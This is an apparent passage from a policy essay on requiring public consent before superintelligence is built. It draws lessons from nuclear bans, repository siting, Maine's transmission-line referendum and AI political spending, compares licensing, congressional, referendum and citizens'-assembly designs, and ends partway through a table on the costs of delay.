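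So the bans probably had little effect for most of their history, but they may matter more now. In July 2026, three months after lifting its ban, New Jersey passed a law to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear power (World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026)). But Sukesh Aghara, who leads the Massachusetts governor's study of nuclear power, told WBUR (2026) that repeal was unlikely to bring new reactors quickly. Julian Cyr, a state senator who wants to keep the referendum, made a similar prediction in the Plymouth Independent, citing Massachusetts' strict health and safety rules.

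This limits what the nuclear bans can show about superintelligence. A ban on something unprofitable costs little and meets little resistance. AI companies are spending heavily and would have strong reasons to get a ban lifted or to move abroad, so a consent requirement would face pressure from the start.

### The case for the laws

Supporters of the bans can point out that they were right about the waste. In 1976 the federal government said it would soon have a repository, and fifty years later it still doesn't. Thousands of tons of spent fuel sit at California's reactors, including San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. In *Congress needs to start over on nuclear waste*, Fettus (2019), a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, described that waste as "marooned" and exposed to tsunamis. The damages utilities received also support the states' economic argument,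 although federal taxpayers paid them rather than local customers.

Bergel (2025), in *No Nukes Then; No Nukes Now*, defends Measure 7 on these grounds. He calls its requirements sensible and complains that the industry, unable to meet them, had brought 13 bills to the Oregon legislature to change or repeal them. McTeague (2025), in *Renewable energy, not nuclear, is the Oregon way*, also cites Trojan, the state's only commercial nuclear plant, which closed after 16 years because its cracked steam tubes were too expensive to repair. On this view, a ban that nobody can lift is working properly, since its purpose is to stop people from making more waste that they can't dispose of.

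The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) makes the opposing case as it applies to that state, starting with the drawbacks of going without reactors. Power companies have kept spent fuel in steel and concrete casks for decades without a release that harmed the public, while a gas plant built instead of a reactor puts its waste into the air. Permanent disposal may have been the wrong condition for lifting the bans, in which case the states that switched to a storage condition were correcting a mistake.

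The people who wrote the bans chose a condition that stood for several worries, including accidents, cost and distrust of the industry. Some opponents of nuclear power would have gone on opposing it after a waste repository opened. A condition on superintelligence could also come to stand for other objections, and meeting it would then settle very little.

### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden each agreed on a waste site, although both gave local people more power to refuse than Nevada had. Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government can't approve a repository unless the host municipality agrees, and neither the cabinet nor parliament can override a refusal. Posiva, a company owned by the country's two nuclear utilities, studied four municipalities and applied to build in Eurajoki, on the west coast. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favor in January 2000, and parliament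 ratified the decision 159 to 3 in May 2001. Posiva has since dug the tunnels, and in 2021 it applied for a license to operate them.

Sweden's version went less smoothly. Its municipalities also have a veto, though the government can override it in exceptional cases if there is no better site. In the 1990s the industry's waste company, SKB, approached two northern towns, Storuman and Malå. Residents of both voted no in referendums, and SKB left. It then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. Two of these, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, competed for the repository, and SKB chose Östhammar in 2009. The council there consented in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, the government approved the project in January 2022, and construction started three years later.

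Eurajoki and Östhammar differed from Nevada in several ways. Both had hosted reactors for decades, and many residents worked at them. They could refuse with little or no risk of being overruled, so listening to the company did not commit them to anything. SKB's owners also agreed to spend up to 2 billion kronor on local development in the two Swedish finalists, with three-quarters going to the one that lost. Nevada had no reactors to protect, and Congress offered it money only after choosing it as the site.

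The level of government also mattered. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, supported finishing the license review, while the state fought it. In Britain in 2013, two district councils near the Sellafield nuclear site voted to continue the search for a repository site in their area, but Cumbria County Council, whose agreement was also required, voted no and ended the search. If only the nearest community had held a veto, as in Finland, both places might have agreed, but people farther away who thought they bore some of the risk would have been ignored.

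Only two successes share most of these features, so nobody can say which feature mattered most. The method also doesn't fully apply to superintelligence. After Malå refused, SKB could look for another town, because a repository needs only one host. If the risk from superintelligence falls on everyone, a company that is refused can only ask the same public again.

### A condition that the applicant could meet

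Sweden also had a conditional ban, and the industry met the condition in about two years. An April 1977 law barred companies from loading fuel into a new reactor until they had shown how and where they could dispose of the waste with complete safety. The utilities had reactors nearly ready and were losing money on them. Within months they set up a joint project, which produced a detailed plan to seal the waste in corrosion-resistant containers deep in the bedrock. The successor to that plan is now under construction at Östhammar.

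California and Sweden wrote similar conditions within a year of each other. Sweden's applied to the companies that wanted the reactors, and they could meet it by doing research. In California, a San Diego utility had to wait for federal officials to approve a disposal technology, and those officials lost nothing if San Diego went without a reactor. Nevada's leaders could do the most to obstruct a repository, and they had strong reasons to do so.

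But a company with a strong reason to meet a condition also has a reason to exaggerate. Sweden demanded complete safety, which was impossible to prove, so the verdict depended on who was judging. In October 1978 the government asked for more drilling before it would accept the plan, and the coalition broke up over nuclear power. A new government accepted the plan the next year, after further drilling. Sweden later used money collected from the nuclear industry to help municipalities and environmental groups check SKB's work.

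Any draft consent requirement should therefore address who certifies that each condition is met and whether anyone able to meet it has a reason to. The Statement on Superintelligence addresses neither. AI companies would have a reason to produce evidence of safety, if the ban allowed the necessary research, but they shouldn't judge it. A scientific body could judge it, but its members might prefer never to be responsible for a favorable finding. Turning the public condition into a vote would create the same weakness, because an official who opposed superintelligence, or feared losing the vote, could never call one. A draft could deal with this by letting a developer apply for a finding, giving a named body a fixed time to answer with published reasons, and making a favorable answer trigger the vote automatically.

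## Statewide votes and the money spent on them

A statewide vote might be the best protection against organized incumbents. A few neighbors can dominate a hearing, and one determined group can delay an apartment block in court, but either would have to persuade many strangers to win a referendum. There is no evidence on this from state nuclear laws, because none has yet led to a vote on a new plant. Maine provided a test in November 2021, when its residents voted on a power line that was already under construction.

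### The line through Maine

In 2017, Central Maine Power, the state's largest utility, proposed a transmission line called the New England Clean Energy Connect. It would carry 1,200 megawatts of hydropower to Massachusetts from Hydro-Québec, which the province of Quebec owns. Massachusetts had preferred a route through New Hampshire, but a state committee there rejected it 7 to 0, so the Massachusetts buyers turned to Maine. Most of the 145-mile route followed an existing corridor. The dispute was mainly about the other 53 miles, where the company would cut a new corridor through commercial timberland.

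By January 2021 the project had all the state and federal permits it needed for the line as a whole, though opponents were still challenging some of them. The company had agreed to clear a strip 54 feet wide in the new section instead of 150, and had to conserve 40,000 acres. It had also promised benefits worth $258 million, including money for rural broadband and heat pumps. Work began on January 18.

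Opponents were meanwhile collecting signatures for their second attempt at a referendum. Maine's highest court had kept the first off the 2020 ballot because the state constitution lets citizens propose only laws, and the measure would have ordered the utilities commission to reverse a single decision. Opponents therefore wrote the new measure as a general law. It banned "high-impact" transmission lines in the Upper Kennebec region, required legislative approval for them elsewhere in the state, and applied retroactively to September 2020, four months before work on this line started. The 54-word ballot question did not name the project. A yes vote was a vote to stop it, and yes won by 59.2 percent to 40.8, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 1, Electric Transmission Line Restrictions and Legislative Approval Initiative (2021)*.

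### Competitors on both sides

The campaign was the most expensive over a ballot measure in Maine's history, and energy companies paid for nearly all of it.

| | Yes (stop the line) | No (let it continue) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $27.95 million | $71.96 million |
| Largest donors | NextEra, $20.20 million; Vistra, $3.61 million; Calpine, $3.26 million | Central Maine Power and affiliates, $48.45 million; Hydro-Québec, $20.59 million |
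| Votes | 243,943 | 168,143 |
| Money raised per vote | $115 | $428 |

NextEra, Vistra and Calpine gave 97 percent of the money on the yes side. NextEra owns the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, and Vistra and Calpine owned gas-fired plants in Maine, so all three stood to lose revenue if cheap hydropower reached New England. NextEra had appealed the line's state permits, and joined the lawsuit that followed the vote. Central Maine Power's parent company, Avangrid, later accused NextEra of breaking antitrust law, partly by using a circuit breaker at Seabrook as a pretext for delay. NextEra replied that it had acted legally, and a court dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2025 (S&P Global).

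So incumbents can also use a referendum to fight a competitor. Companies that had failed to stop one before the utilities commission then asked voters to stop it. But the utility on the other side was also an incumbent, with a monopoly on delivering electricity to most of the state, and it lost despite having more than two and a half times as much money.

The plant owners' advertising decided the result only if it changed at least 37,900 votes, about one in eleven, from no to yes. That is possible, but many people had their own reasons to vote yes. Central Maine Power had a history of billing problems and poor customer-service rankings, as WBUR (2021) reported, and regulators had fined it $10 million the year before. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities, wrote that distrust of the company largely drove the opposition, along with concern that the line would cut through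 the North Woods while most of the benefits went to Massachusetts. State legislator Jennifer Poirier complained that Maine was giving up too much for 38 permanent jobs.

The competitors' money probably mattered most in getting the question onto the ballot. The yes side spent more than $2 million collecting signatures, over three times what No CMP Corridor, the group that led the campaign, raised in total. A company with a commercial motive thus gave unhappy voters a chance to vote, and they may well have voted the same way without its advertisements. Nobody can tell from a single result how much the advertisements influenced the vote and how much voters' existing unhappiness did.

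Maine's vote also excluded the Massachusetts households that would use the power. Similarly, residents of one district can refuse a wind farm that would benefit nine others.

### What the vote changed

The developer sued the next day. Governor Janet Mills, who had urged people to vote no, asked the developer to stop work out of respect for the result, and it stopped on November 19. By the day of the vote, the developer had spent nearly $450 million, about 43 percent of the expected cost.

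In August 2022 Maine's highest court ruled that the new law could not stop the line if the company had already acquired a "vested right" to build it. *NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks and Lands* (Stanfill, 2022) set out three conditions for such a right. The company must hold a final permit that is no longer open to appeal. The law must have changed afterwards in a way that would end or severely limit the permitted work. And the company must already have spent substantial sums in good faith, on a schedule it did not create or speed up to support its legal claim.

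The state argued that the developer couldn't have acted in good faith, because it started work knowing that opponents were circulating a petition. Chief Justice Valerie Stanfill rejected this, since in January 2021 nobody knew whether the petition would qualify. The court left the facts to a trial, and in April 2023 a jury decided 9–0 that the developer could finish the line. The opponents did not appeal.

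Construction had stopped for almost two years. The contract with the Massachusetts utilities let the suppliers recover any costs caused by a change in the law, so electricity customers in Massachusetts paid for the delay. It added $521 million, raising the project's cost by about half to just over $1.5 billion (CommonWealth Beacon).

The line began commercial operation on January 16, 2026 (EIA, *New transmission line connecting Hydro-Quebec to ISO-NE begins commercial operations*, 2026), nearly ten years after Massachusetts announced its plan to buy the power (Canary Media, *Finally, New England’s clean-energy transmission line is ready to go*). Soon afterwards, Hydro-Québec restricted exports during a cold snap because Quebec needed the electricity (Energi Media, *Hydro-Québec’s New England Clean Energy Connect Begins Operations, Faces Early Winter Test*). Opponents could fairly ask how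 reliable the supply is, though one cold snap is weak evidence.

Maine's referendum caused an expensive delay but didn't stop the project. The voters' law still applied to future lines, but in 2025 the legislature exempted any line that wins a contract through a state-run competitive process. The bill passed the House 74 to 69 and the Senate 18 to 16.

### Whether money works better for "no"

Political scientists used to think that money could help defeat a ballot measure but did little to pass one. Stratmann (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns*, quotes the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber, who rejected the idea that "economic interest groups buy policy outcomes" through such votes because she found the evidence too weak.

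The older findings may be misleading because a campaign's spending depends partly on how much support it already has. Suppose every $1 million of advertising adds one percentage point to the yes vote. One measure starts with 60 percent support, so its backers spend nothing and it wins with 60. Another starts with 45 percent, so its backers spend $6 million and it wins with 51. Comparing the two results would suggest that advertising reduces support, because the advertised measure finished nine points lower, even though the advertising raised its support by six points and changed the outcome.

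To get around this problem, Stratmann (2006), in *Is spending more potent for or against a proposition?*, compared how the same California measure did in places that saw more or fewer television ads about it, using data from 2000 to 2004. Advertising by both sides affected the results, and supporters got at least as much for their money as opponents did. Jaquet, Sciarini and Gava, in *Can't buy me votes?*, say that recent American studies generally find that spending works for both supporters and challengers.

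*Why Initiative 'No' Ads Work Better on Voters*, however, summarizes two survey experiments in which arguments against a measure consistently produced more no votes, while arguments in favor had little effect. It attributes the difference to people responding more strongly to negative claims, not to attachment to the status quo.

Both results could be right. An experiment measures how one argument affects someone who has just read it, whereas a real campaign can repeat its message, answer its opponents and get its supporters to the polls. A yes campaign can also use negative arguments, as in Maine, where the yes side warned of damaged forests and an untrustworthy utility, and the no side had to defend the utility. The side that spent more lost in Maine, as it did on California's Proposition 45, where that side wanted a yes vote.

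On a ballot to lift a ban on superintelligence, opponents would be asking for a no vote and would also have the more frightening message. If the experiments are a good guide, companies seeking permission would start at a disadvantage and would have to spend more to overcome it. Stratmann's results suggest that spending more could help them. However, California's measures mostly concerned familiar subjects such as taxes and schools, and advertising might have more effect on a question voters have never considered.

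### AI money in the 2026 elections

The closest evidence of who would pay for a campaign on superintelligence comes from the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

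The industry's money went to both sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to it on condition that none of the money went to elections (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

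Groups seeking stricter rules spent more. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses a slightly lower total, puts their spending at $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by groups favoring light regulation.

| Group | Who funds or leads it | General-election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races; won one close race and several safe seats |
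| Public First | Amodei and Anthropic researchers, among others | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and two teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune (2026)).

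In November, the AI industry spent the most on a competitive race in South Carolina, where two super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. The winner, Annie Andrews, used the money against Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future started with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent. AI had become so unpopular that spending could hurt the candidate it was meant to help. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

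These results are poor evidence of how well political money works. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together between them opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans (both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted). Public First had a similar message for both parties, but its candidates' results mostly followed party lines. In Florida's 25th District, it spent about $857,000 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat on whom Leading the Future spent less than a third as much.

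Success in the primaries is equally hard to interpret. When CNBC reported on the races, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, but a group that wants allies in Congress has good reason to back likely winners. Referendums have no party labels, so advertising might matter more in them, and they have no safe seats where a group could pick up easy wins.

### Who would pay for a national vote

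Supporters of stricter AI rules outspent opponents in 2026, but a campaign to keep a ban on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have more money than one to lift it. Some of the supporters' money came from people who build AI, and someone can support safeguards and still want superintelligence built. If voters were asked whether to allow it, donors who fought each other in Manhattan might fund the same side.

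The possible gains from superintelligence could also justify a far larger campaign than any so far. If permission to build it were worth $100 billion to a company, and spending $500 million raised the chance of a yes vote by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $1 billion, twice the cost. Few people would have a financial reason to fund the opposition, so money could favor building, the reverse of the usual housing dispute.

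The scope of the vote would affect who funds the campaigns. If voters had to approve each company's system separately, as Oregon's law requires for each nuclear plant, a company that was behind would have the same motive NextEra had to finance opposition to a competitor. It could do so through a local safety group, keeping its own name out of the advertisements. If voters instead decided on superintelligence in general, the leading developers would have more reason to cooperate. Separate votes would give opponents more money, but from donors who might want approval for their own systems a year later.

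Dean Ball expects entrenched economic actors to use AI rules against competition, and Maxwell Tabarrok names drivers' unions and copyright holders among them. The 2026 elections provide only limited evidence for this. Guardrails Alliance drew money from the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, both of which represent people whose work AI could change. Gage lists no copyright holders or drivers' unions among the main funders. The teachers may also have been thinking of their students, so their donations don't prove they wanted to protect their jobs.

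Threatened professions have generally found legislatures and courts more useful than statewide votes. The Teamsters persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, though Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Authors sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books, and the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. A legislature or a court can give one group what it wants without asking the rest of the public. In a national campaign, a union would have to persuade millions of people who might like cheaper deliveries, and it couldn't trade its consent for a special exemption, as it might on Ball's imagined board of stakeholders. A vote therefore offers some protection from the groups that critics of AI rules worry about most, but less from companies that can afford to campaign nationwide.

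### Paying for persuasion, and being bound by the answer

A drafter in the United States can't solve the problem of money in ballot campaigns by banning corporate spending. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending on most ballot questions unrelated to their business. Even that law would have let an AI company campaign on AI. A draft could instead require advertisements to name the companies that fund them, including those that give through another group, and give both sides public money to make their case. Limits on foreign money would also need careful drafting. In 2023, after Hydro-Québec's campaign, Maine's voters banned spending by foreign governments and the companies they control, but a federal judge blocked the ban the next year.

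The timing of a vote affects whether the result binds. In Maine, voters tried to revoke permission the developer already had. Under a consent requirement, a company would have no permission until voters gave it, so it couldn't easily claim a vested right to continue. This protection depends on the prohibition taking effect before companies have permits for the work it covers. Even then, a company might legally spend tens of billions of dollars on computers and research, then tell voters that voting no would waste the money.

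A yes vote could be harder to reverse than a no vote. Suppose the public approved superintelligence, a company spent heavily relying on that approval, and researchers then found a serious danger. The company could argue, as the developer in Maine did, that it had a right to finish. Federal courts tend to give Congress more freedom to change the rules for businesses than Maine's court gave its voters, but a lawsuit could still take longer than the work. A draft should therefore specify who can pay to persuade voters, whether legislators can override the result, and whether the public can withdraw its consent after a company has started building.

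## Testing four designs for consent to superintelligence

A rule that nobody may build superintelligence without public consent could use any of several procedures, and each would repeat different parts of the permitting record. Four designs cover most of a drafter's choices:

- Under an agency license, a company applies to a federal regulator, the public comments, and people unhappy with the decision can go to court.
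- Under a ban that only an act of Congress can lift, elected members decide on the public's behalf.
- In a national referendum, voters decide whether to lift the ban.
- In a citizens' assembly, a lottery picks ordinary people who study the question and send a finding to Congress, which then decides.

The table shows the estimated risk that each design would repeat a failure seen in permitting, nuclear bans or ballot campaigns. The ratings are judgments based on the assumption that the drafter takes no special precautions.

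| Question | Agency license | Act of Congress | National referendum | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can opponents tie up an approval in court? | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can objectors trade their consent for private gain? | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Will the people heard be unrepresentative? | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Can one place refuse for everyone? | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
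| Can the decision stall because nobody has to make it? | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Can money or a later legislature undo the result? | Medium | High | High | Medium |

All four designs leave a refused company free to build in another country, unless other governments adopt the same rule.

### The license

The license should resemble NEPA most, because both involve an agency, a file of evidence, public comments and a judge. Max Tegmark described such a license in the debate Shapira hosted. He cited nuclear reactors as one model, saying that their builders must calculate that a meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years before they get permission to start. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also favors licensing. He thinks it should be illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear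 safety standards, on evidence at least as detailed as regulators now demand for nuclear power or commercial flight.

Opponents could challenge each license in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, much as they challenge NEPA reviews, but the 2026 limits on NEPA lawsuits wouldn't protect the license. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so a judge would ultimately decide whether a system counted as superintelligence. NEPA itself covers federal permits, so unless Congress exempted these licenses, the agency might have to publish an environmental study of superintelligence before granting one.

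The plaintiffs could be different, though. Federal courts look for a personal injury that has happened or is about to happen. A rival company losing customers can usually show one, but a citizen who fears extinction shares that fear with everyone else and can't prove that the danger is imminent. Competitors might therefore be able to sue when much of the public can't, and a competitor could ask for a lot in return for dropping its case.

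Licensing stops resembling environmental review when the agency refuses a project. NEPA requires an agency to study a project's harms but allows it to approve the project anyway, so lawsuits nearly always attack approvals. A licensing agency can say no, and the refused company can sue. Makers of flavored e-cigarettes did this after the Food and Drug Administration rejected their products, and they won in a federal appeals court before the Supreme Court sided with the agency in 2025. AI developers could afford a much longer fight, and an agency facing one might find it easier to approve than to refuse, which is the opposite of the problem critics see in environmental review.

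The license is also better than the other designs at forcing a decision. The applicant wants an answer and has a reason to produce the evidence, as Sweden's reactor owners did, and the statute can set the agency a deadline. But the public never agrees to anything, since the regulated companies would probably supply most of the comments and the agency needn't follow them. A license could meet the Statement on Superintelligence's scientific condition, but a drafter would need another way to secure "strong public buy-in."

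### Congress

A ban that only Congress can lift would avoid most lawsuits, since a judge can't send a statute back because the hearings were poor. But it would have more of the vetoes that Fukuyama originally complained about. The House, the Senate and the president would normally all have to agree, and under the Senate's filibuster rule 41 senators can stop most bills. The 21 least populous states, with about 11 percent of the country's people, have 42 senators, enough to do so. Any holdout could ask for something in return, such as an exemption for a local company.

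Congress is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that AI could go from an "amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the several years that Congress can take to act. This slowness would protect a ban once it became law, but until then it would help developers, who might finish building superintelligence before the ban passed.

The ban could remain in place for years because nobody in Congress would have to call a vote on lifting it. State nuclear bans lasted for decades in much the same way. But Congress could also repeal the ban in one paragraph of a spending bill, without finding that superintelligence was safe. It could repeal the other three designs the same way if they rest on an ordinary statute.

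An act of Congress may not count as public consent, because voters choose their representatives on dozens of issues at once. A member who campaigned on taxes and health care has the authority to vote on superintelligence, but winning the election is little evidence of what constituents think of it.

### A national referendum

The United States has never held a national referendum, and the Constitution contains no procedure for one. It gives federal lawmaking power to Congress, so a popular vote that made law by itself would almost certainly need a constitutional amendment. An amendment takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, so the 13 smallest states, with less than 5 percent of the population, could block it. The country came closest to adopting a national referendum in 1938, when the House voted 209 to 188 against taking up the Ludlow Amendment. It would have required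 a national vote before the country went to war, unless an enemy attacked first.

Congress has two easier options. It could hold an advisory vote, which it could ignore, or pass a law under which the ban ends automatically if a majority votes yes. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a law that imposed federal inspection on a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. Congress had made the rule, and the growers' vote decided only whether it took effect. No court has ruled on whether the whole electorate could trigger a law in this way. Running the vote would also be difficult, because states conduct American elections and Congress probably can't order them to hold a federal referendum. It could pay willing states, but residents of the others would need another way to vote.

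A referendum draws a more representative public than a housing hearing does, and opponents can't easily sell their consent. If a single national majority decided, no state could refuse on behalf of the others. But if an official must first certify that superintelligence is safe, the vote may never happen, as in Oregon. If it does happen, companies can spend heavily to influence it and then fight the result in court, as in Maine.

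### A citizens' assembly

*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, proposes deliberation on a much larger scale than one country. AI companies would first ask their users what they want AI to do and what it should never do. AI models would combine the answers into a draft within months, and people would then debate it with each other online. Over several years, local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the result. Landemore compares the force of the final document to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce but governments and campaigners cite.

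Landemore has some evidence that the middle stage is practical. In 2022 Meta held small online discussions with a total of nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users don't represent humanity and the models that summarize their answers aren't value-neutral. A worse problem for a consent rule is that the companies seeking permission would run the consultation.

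A national assembly on a single question could avoid that conflict by having a public body choose the members and the witnesses. Lobbyists couldn't cultivate members years in advance, since nobody would know who the members would be. But politicians decide what happens to the finding. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion, the government put the question to voters, and 66 percent agreed in 2018. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected some himself, and the law that followed weakened many others.

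Congress has set itself a deadline before, in order to close military bases. Members used to protect the bases in their own districts, so few closed. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close. Once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days. A consent law could similarly require both houses to vote on the assembly's finding by a fixed date without amending it, though either house could later change its rules.

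The assembly gets the best ratings partly because its finding is only advisory, and opponents rarely sue over advice. If Congress gave the finding legal force, opponents would sue and lobby, and a court might hold that the assembly's members need a formal appointment because they exercise federal power.

### One decision or thousands

Federal agencies complete about 100,000 environmental reviews a year, so a little waste in each adds up. But consent to superintelligence might need only one decision. Even a $1 billion national vote would cost only about $3 per American, a small price for settling such a question.

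The one decision is hard to identify. Bostrom notes that there may be no specific moment at which anyone launches superintelligence, only a series of advances. Carlsmith thinks restraint should work in stages, with fresh approval at each new level of ability, because safety at one level doesn't guarantee safety at the next. Requiring a vote at every stage would bring back the long chain of approvals that makes permitting slow.

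Repeated votes could also favor the developers. Suppose each vote had a 10 percent chance of passing, independent of the others. After ten votes, the chance of at least one yes would be 65 percent, and one might be enough to lift the ban. A drafter could set a minimum interval between votes, or ask the public to approve a set of rules once and leave the later stages to an agency.

### Who bears the harm and who gains

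Unlike a village deciding on a wind farm, voters in a national referendum on superintelligence would share both the danger and the benefits, which gives them better reason to weigh the two honestly. But Americans are only about 4 percent of humanity. Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that consent from a "solid majority of the world's population" is reasonable to ask for. No existing body could hold a worldwide vote. Without one, if Americans rejected superintelligence, they would withhold possible benefits from other countries, and if they approved it, they would expose those countries to a danger they had not accepted.

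People within one country would have different interests too. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less time to wait for new medicine than a healthy 20-year-old, and someone who is poor or miserable has less to lose. If they considered only themselves, these people should want superintelligence sooner, but an old person might put a grandchild's safety first.

In housing, the best-organized interest usually opposes building, but with superintelligence the best-organized interest would gain from building. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A consent procedure might therefore have the opposite fault from a zoning board and approve too easily.

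Dean Ball warns instead about entrenched economic actors. Both accounts could be right at different times, with developers dominating at first and threatened professions mobilizing as they lose work. Developers also don't always want fewer limits. Karpf notes that Amodei called for slower development when his company was winning the race, and a company in that position could gain from a limit that held its rivals back. Amodei may be sincere, but a drafter can't treat a leading company's support for a limit as evidence that the limit is strict.

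### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A city that wrongly refuses an apartment block can approve it next year, and people harmed by a bad building can sue its owner. Ball generally prefers to rely on lawsuits, letting companies release new technology as long as they aren't reckless and pay for the harm they cause. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball agreed that lawsuits can't deal with a disaster of that size, or even with a pandemic whose damages exceeded everything the responsible company owned. This limit on lawsuits is the best reason for requiring permission in advance.

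Refusal can also do irreversible harm, because people die while the world waits. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long known for warning about AI, makes this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

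In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, assuming medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching immediately would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97 percent, since even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years.

A second model allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Under Bostrom's formula, if the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years. But if the 50 percent risk fell by only a hundredth each year, it would be best to launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

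Carlsmith questions the death rate behind these results. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, based on 40 years of remaining life. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people actually die each year, or 0.75 percent. Using that rate in the formula lengthens the eight-month delay to more than eleven years. Bostrom's rate accounts for today's young people growing old, so it suits a wait of several decades better than a wait of a few years.

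Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future generations when the whole human future is at risk. Bostrom put off that analysis. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that other important factors would affect which date was best overall. He also writes that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom regards Bostrom's narrow focus as a "deniability clause" and holds him responsible for what he chose to publish first.

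Haggstrom's main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand years of life. The complaint doesn't depend on that guess, because even a surgeon who is right about the odds needs the patient's consent.

### Whether a pause would end

Bostrom fears that a short pause could become a "de facto permaban". He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people would think "not today". The pause could also become permanent without any weakness of will. If younger people always replaced the people in charge before they grew old, those in charge would always be healthy enough to benefit from waiting.

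Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent when a company that is ahead slows down voluntarily, because its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium carries more risk, particularly if it results from a popular movement against AI. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the most, since development could not continue anywhere. A public consent rule would probably need a popular movement to become law, so on Bostrom's account it would have a high risk of becoming permanent from the start.

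The state nuclear bans support only part of this. Their conditions went unmet for decades, but several legislatures repealed the bans once they wanted the electricity, and superintelligence would be worth far more. Carlsmith thinks never building it would be a serious mistake, but he doubts permanent refusal is possible, because enforcement would be too imperfect. He worries more about setting the standard too high. A rule that required formal proof of safety, or near-unanimity among scientists, would not account for the pandemics and nuclear wars that might happen in the meantime. The Statement's "broad scientific consensus" could become such a rule, depending on how many dissenters it allowed.

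Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from the real system. The Statement calls for consent before development. A vote after development would give voters better evidence, but by then the system might escape or be stolen, and its owner would have spent a fortune on it.

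Even the later evidence could mislead voters. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 percent risk would therefore pass three tests in a row about half the time, if its risk stayed the same. Voters would need to know both whether the system passed and how often a dangerous one would pass.

### What waiting has to buy

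The following rule shows why delay means something different for a solar farm than for superintelligence. Waiting is worthwhile when the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, times the loss it would cause, exceeds the benefit given up each year, times the years of waiting. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Solar farm | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a catastrophe | $100 million | $8,000 trillion |
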